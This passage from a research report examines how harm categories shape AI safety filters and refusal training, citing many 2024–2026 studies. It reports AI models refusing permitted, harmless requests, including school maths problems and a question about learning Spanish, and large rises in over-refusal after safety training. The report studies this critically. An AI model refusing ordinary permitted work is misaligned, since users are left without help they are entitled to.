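| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, given the policy | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| Shieldstral, given the policy | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |

Iris had an advantage because it was tested on the policy it was trained to apply. The low limit on false alarms also hurt the reasoning models, whose scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, leaving little room to adjust the threshold. But a company that reviews millions of conversations needs such a limit, and it could also train a filter on its own policy.

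The results on public benchmarks depended much more on whose definition of harm the researchers used. Ovalle and colleagues removed about 16% of the items because two language models both flagged the original labels as conflicting with Reflection's policy. Nearly nine in ten of the removed items had been labelled harmful. Ovalle and colleagues report results with and without these items. For requests, Shieldstral was very slightly ahead of Iris on the complete benchmarks, with an average F1 of 0.819 against 0.816. After the removals, Iris led by 0.941 to 0.874.

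Fixed lists are also kept because they save computing power. According to Maginative, OpenAI has spent up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal policy-reading model should examine. If those classifiers don't recognise a type of harm, the more capable model may never examine it, even when the written policy clearly prohibits it.

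## How categories shape what a model refuses

A safety filter does not change the model itself. Developers also train the model to refuse, and they use harm categories to choose the training examples.

### From a category to a training example

Training data for refusals often starts with a harm taxonomy. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a study of how to reduce mistaken refusals, bases its harmful prompts on two existing taxonomies, one from Meta's work on Llama 3 and the other from SORRY-Bench. The prompts fall into seven groups: violent crimes, hate and discrimination, privacy, fake news, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and guns and illegal weapons. Neither fraud nor hacking has its own group, although both were common in earlier datasets.

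Each category then needs prompts, which language models can write in bulk. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) divided political persuasion into subtopics, then into specific aims, and finally into requests from different kinds of user, producing 40,293 harmful prompts. *SHARD* (2026) also generates the guidelines for a category from its name, so adding a new kind of harm takes only a new name. But a name doesn't specify everything the category covers. For example, AILuminate's definition of hate doesn't cover insults about someone's politics, and a model given only the word "hate" might well include them.

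Each prompt also needs a good answer, which researchers obtain in several ways:

- *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents, paired 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with eight short refusals, used in rotation.
- López-Ávila and colleagues instructed the model to refuse, then kept the answers that a safety filter recognised as refusals.
- Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, let one model answer the harmful request, then had another model criticise and rewrite the answer according to a written set of principles.

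Some prompts can drop out at this stage. López-Ávila and colleagues got no acceptable refusal for 19.88% of prompts when they made one attempt at each. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. The prompts that fail may be the hardest ones, so discarding them could leave a category that looks well covered but lacks its most difficult cases.

If a developer uses a filter to decide which answers are harmful, the model won't learn to refuse harms the filter doesn't cover. On elections, for example, Llama Guard 3 covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, so a developer who relied on its labels couldn't teach a model to refuse targeted political manipulation.

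Fine-tuning then makes the chosen answers more likely. A model that saw only refusals could learn to refuse everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined objective as

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless prompt, helpful answer)

Here, ℓ increases as the model becomes less likely to give the desired answer, and training reduces L. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers during training, and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

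*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that examples of refusals were particularly effective at keeping a model safe during later fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a refusal gives the model a clearer signal than other safe answers do.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

A model could learn each category separately, or it could learn something general about harmful requests. The most direct way to find out is to train it on one category and test it on others. The few researchers who have done this used small open models.

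Del Pinal and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B for helpfulness but not safety, then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many categories in some runs, only harassment in others, and only illegal activity in the rest. The team repeated each run with four sets of principles, three based on ethical theories and one on deference to humans. The table gives the share of HarmBench prompts that got a harmful answer, averaged over the four sets of principles.

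| Test category | No safety training | Trained on many categories | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal activity | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
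| All 240 prompts | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Only two of these results are clean tests of an unseen category. Del Pinal and colleagues removed anything about weapons from the harassment examples and anything about misinformation from the illegal activity examples. They didn't remove weapons from the illegal activity examples, so the 9% for chemical and biological prompts may partly reflect direct training on weapons.

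In the two clean tests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 98% to 39% and from 91% to 20%. Most of the improvement carried over to the new category. But a model trained only on harassment still gave a harmful answer to nearly four in ten chemical and biological prompts, about four times the rate of a model trained on many categories. If a taxonomy left out a harm this severe, a developer couldn't rely on training in other categories to prevent it.

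The principles used to write the refusals mattered too. After training on harassment alone, the model based on virtue ethics gave harmful answers to 9% of misinformation prompts, compared with 52% for the deferential model.

Over-refusal may account for some of the improvement, but Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test for it. López-Ávila and colleagues did find over-refusal after training Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion. On three benchmarks covering many other harms, the model's unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, its refusals of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble dangerous ones, rose from five to 185. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the gain in safety from the increase in over-refusal.

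This much over-refusal is avoidable. An earlier method, ThinkSafe, trained the same model on many kinds of harmful prompts. This reduced unsafe answers to an average of 5.6% on the same three benchmarks, and the model refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts. The two projects also differed in training time and data, so the broader range of categories may not explain the difference.

Copyright seems to be an exception to the pattern. Del Pinal and colleagues excluded it from their results because even the models trained on many categories did badly on it, probably for lack of good copyright examples in the training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a filter trained without four randomly chosen risk topics. The filter did about as well as a fully trained version on three of them, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. A likely reason is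 that a request for the full text of a novel looks much like any other request for text, whereas requests for a bomb and for a virus both sound dangerous. If so, leaving a category out of a taxonomy matters most when the harmful requests look ordinary, as requests for fake reviews and unlicensed financial advice often do.

### What the categories have in common inside a model

Researchers can also look for categories in a model's internal activity. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 types of refusal in three models. Six types concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four covered requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the idea that it was human. The last was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

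Each type corresponded to its own direction in the model's internal activity. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in style. Strengthening the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions from SORRY-Bench produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of internal features, with more specialised features added for particular subjects and styles.

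Joad and colleagues' main results may make the directions look a little more alike than they are. At the strengths reported, most of the models refused nearly everything, so any differences between the directions would be hard to see. One clear exception was in Qwen, where strengthening the direction for incomplete requests didn't increase refusals of harmful prompts at all. The three models were also small, and the researchers make no claim about much larger ones.

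In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 about its own instructions, questions it normally declined by describing itself as an AI model. When they strengthened the direction associated with harmful content, the model still refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same strength had no such effect. In a related experiment, the model refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The vocabulary test used only ten prompts and one family of models, but it suggests that the reason given in a refusal is weak evidence of which rule, if any, the model applied.

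In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones in 11 categories. To isolate what was specific to each category, they removed the part of its signal that it shared with harm in general, then added the remainder while the model processed harmless requests. For hate and adult content, the remainder still made harmless requests register as harmful in all three models they tested. For several other categories, it had almost no effect.

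Judging a request harmful and refusing it were also partly separate. In Qwen, the remainder for hate increased harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The figures for illegal activity were 5.1 points and 7.1%. The ranking of categories was very similar across models for harm judgments but less similar for refusals. This might reflect differences in how companies train their models to refuse, though Park and colleagues didn't test that.

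The 11 categories in this experiment have nearly the same names as those in HEx-PHI, which were taken from OpenAI's 2023 usage policy. That policy may therefore have influenced the questions researchers ask about how models represent harm.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that when models fail to refuse, their ability to produce harmful answers depends heavily on a tiny share of their parameters, between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. Disabling the parameters that mattered for one harm, such as malware, also greatly reduced harmful answers about others, including hate speech and physical harm. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, but they refused harmless questions about financial advice more often.

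These parameters were easier to separate from a model's useful abilities in models with safety training than in versions without it. This result is consistent with safety training teaching models to treat different harms as one kind of thing. Orgad and colleagues caution that more training of any kind could contribute to the difference, although one model without explicit safety training showed no such separation in one of their tests.

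A developer can deliberately train a model to make finer distinctions between harm categories. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to begin each refusal with a marker that names its category. The developer can then adjust how readily the model refuses in one category without retraining the model. Together, the studies suggest that by default models learn a general tendency to refuse, along with some category-specific knowledge, and that stronger distinctions require training designed to produce them.

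### Why harmless requests get refused

If refusals share a common core, training on one category can easily affect harmless requests. Xue and colleagues explain how this happens using a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The deception makes the request harmful, but training also pairs the refusal with harmless wording in the prompt, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". They call such wording a refusal trigger.

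Researchers tested the idea by taking harmful prompts from a training set and removing only the harmful parts. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded these harmless prompts in three stages, each less similar to the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused them before and after safety training.

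| Harmless prompt | Before training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Harmless examples added (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Moderately reworded | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general idea kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When the training included harmless examples, the model refused prompts less often as their wording became less similar to that of the harmful prompts. Similarity therefore accounts for much of the refusal behavior, but it can't account for all of it, because the model refused 45% of the least similar prompts, compared with 2% before training.

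The harmless examples in that experiment were general instructions from a public dataset, Alpaca, with little connection to the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 of them with 248 examples built from the refusal triggers themselves. These are the averages for the same Llama 3 model on five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones:

| Harmless training examples | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
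|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% |

The matched examples made the model far more useful and only modestly less safe, although it still refused over four times as many harmless prompts as before training. With the general examples, it refused 96% of school maths problems. No company would accept that in a product, so commercial models must have had gentler or better balanced training. The experiment shows how over-refusal can arise, but it gives little evidence of how common it is in commercial models.

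López-Ávila and colleagues reached a similar solution by writing pairs of prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, so the model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and 64 more harmful ones. That might be a good trade for political persuasion, but it would be a terrible one for nerve agents.

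To train a model on pairs of violations and harmless content that resembles them, developers need examples of both, but a taxonomy that lists only prohibited content covers only the violations. Platform rulebooks could help with the harmless examples, because their exceptions describe acceptable content that closely resembles a violation. Meta's rules on threats, for example, distinguish between making a threat and reposting one to raise awareness. Developers could turn each exception into a harmless training example and pair it with the violation it resembles.

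Over-refusal also varies widely by subject. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models and measured the gap between each model's best and worst category within a test. The average gap was 16.8 points for refusing harmful requests and 41.1 for answering harmless ones. A developer who checks only the overall over-refusal rate could therefore miss a subject on which the model refuses many harmless requests.

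### Judging the answer instead of the request

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering question but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

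Safe-completion training focuses on what the answer contains. Each safety-related training prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, that has a written specification of what is safe. In the first stage, a model reads the specification and answers the prompt. A new model is trained on the prompt and answer without the specification, so it has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them. It learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general information, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives.

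In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer receives a score between 0 and 1 for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it offers a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. The following scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
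|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice on prevention | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Full instructions for stealing a particular model | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The reward gives the model little incentive to refuse outright and none to give full instructions. But OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, and multiplication doesn't quite achieve this. In the third row, an answer with a small violation scores higher than a fully compliant one because it is more helpful. How strict the training is in practice depends on how much the scoring model marks down borderline answers.

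OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. The request still matters, because a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information is otherwise allowed.

OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Two-thirds of the prompts were illicit requests, 13.65% involved hate, 9.81% sensitive information and 9.41% erotic content. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. In the test of the experimental models, safe completion mostly maintained or improved safety, with the clearest gains on malicious hate requests and ambiguous illicit requests. It did slightly worse on openly malicious illicit requests, though OpenAI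 thinks the additional failures were probably less serious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in all four categories.

Automated graders applied OpenAI's own policies in these tests, which could favour a model trained on the same policies. OpenAI therefore also asked outside reviewers to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without showing them the policy:

| Comparison | Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
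|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that comparison, helpfulness improved a lot and safety improved slightly. GPT-5's failures were also less severe than o3's. On prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

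The method resembles platforms' graded enforcement, because a model trained this way can leave out the dangerous details instead of refusing. The reward also depends on severity. But a platform's milder penalties usually apply to content that already exists, while a model can produce a safer version from the start.

A benchmark that counts only refusals as safe could penalise harmless answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models and scored their answers for both refusal and harmfulness. The two measures disagreed, and the effect of fine-tuning on safety depended on the benchmark and evaluator. In some runs, the fine-tuned model replied to safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard often labelled these meaningless answers unsafe. A developer could therefore improve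 a model's score with one evaluator while its score with another stayed the same or fell.

### Do developers train towards benchmarks?

It is hard to establish whether developers train their models on the categories that popular benchmarks test.

Researchers use benchmark material for training. *Before Retrieval Begins* took its 80 harmful training requests from HarmBench and tested the models on 296 others from the same benchmark. This is a legitimate test of whether refusals carry over to new requests, but it can't show whether they carry over to harms HarmBench leaves out. *Think Before Refusal* used SORRY-Bench's categories to design its training data. Neither paper aimed to make a commercial product look safer.

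Meta trained its Llama Guard 3 filter on the MLCommons hazard taxonomy, which is also the basis of the AILuminate benchmark. A company that put this filter in front of its chatbot would be screening for much the same harms that the benchmark tests. This overlap is legitimate because MLCommons wanted developers to adopt its standard, but a good AILuminate result for such a system would be weak evidence of safety outside those categories.

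The evidence for chat models is indirect. Deniz and colleagues found that models' safety varied considerably between categories. Grok 3, for example, scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. They argue that safety training has an effect like overfitting, in which a model does well on cases that resemble its training data and poorly on new ones.

Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Deniz and colleagues didn't have the companies' training data, so they couldn't check whether the strong categories were the ones that developers had trained on. Some categories may just be harder than others. The gap between a model's best and worst category also tends to grow with the number of categories, even if all the differences are due to chance. The gap for refusing harmful requests was the second-smallest of the nine areas they measured. The largest,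 47.0 points, was for resisting different styles of jailbreak, which depends more on how users phrase requests than on which harms a taxonomy lists.

A close match between the harms a model refuses well and a benchmark's categories wouldn't show that the model's developer trained it with the benchmark in mind. An OpenAI model trained to follow the company's 2023 usage policy would have learned to refuse the harms in HEx-PHI even if nobody at the company had looked at the benchmark.

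A better test would compare how a developer's models changed after a benchmark appeared, both on the harms it lists and on similar harms it omits:

training effect ≈ (fall in violations on listed harms) − (fall in violations on omitted harms)

Suppose a company's violation rate falls from 20% to 5% on AILuminate's categories, and from 20% to 12% on bullying and fake reviews, which AILuminate omits. The first drop is 7 percentage points larger (15 − 8). Testers would also need to check for over-refusal. Even then, the difference would probably underestimate the categories' effect, because experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that training on listed harms also reduces violations on omitted ones. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

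Keeping the official prompts secret, as MLCommons does, doesn't stop a developer from concentrating on the twelve published categories. A benchmark could also keep a few categories secret and change them each year. That would give developers a reason to train for a wider range of harms, but they could fairly object to being graded on rules they hadn't seen.
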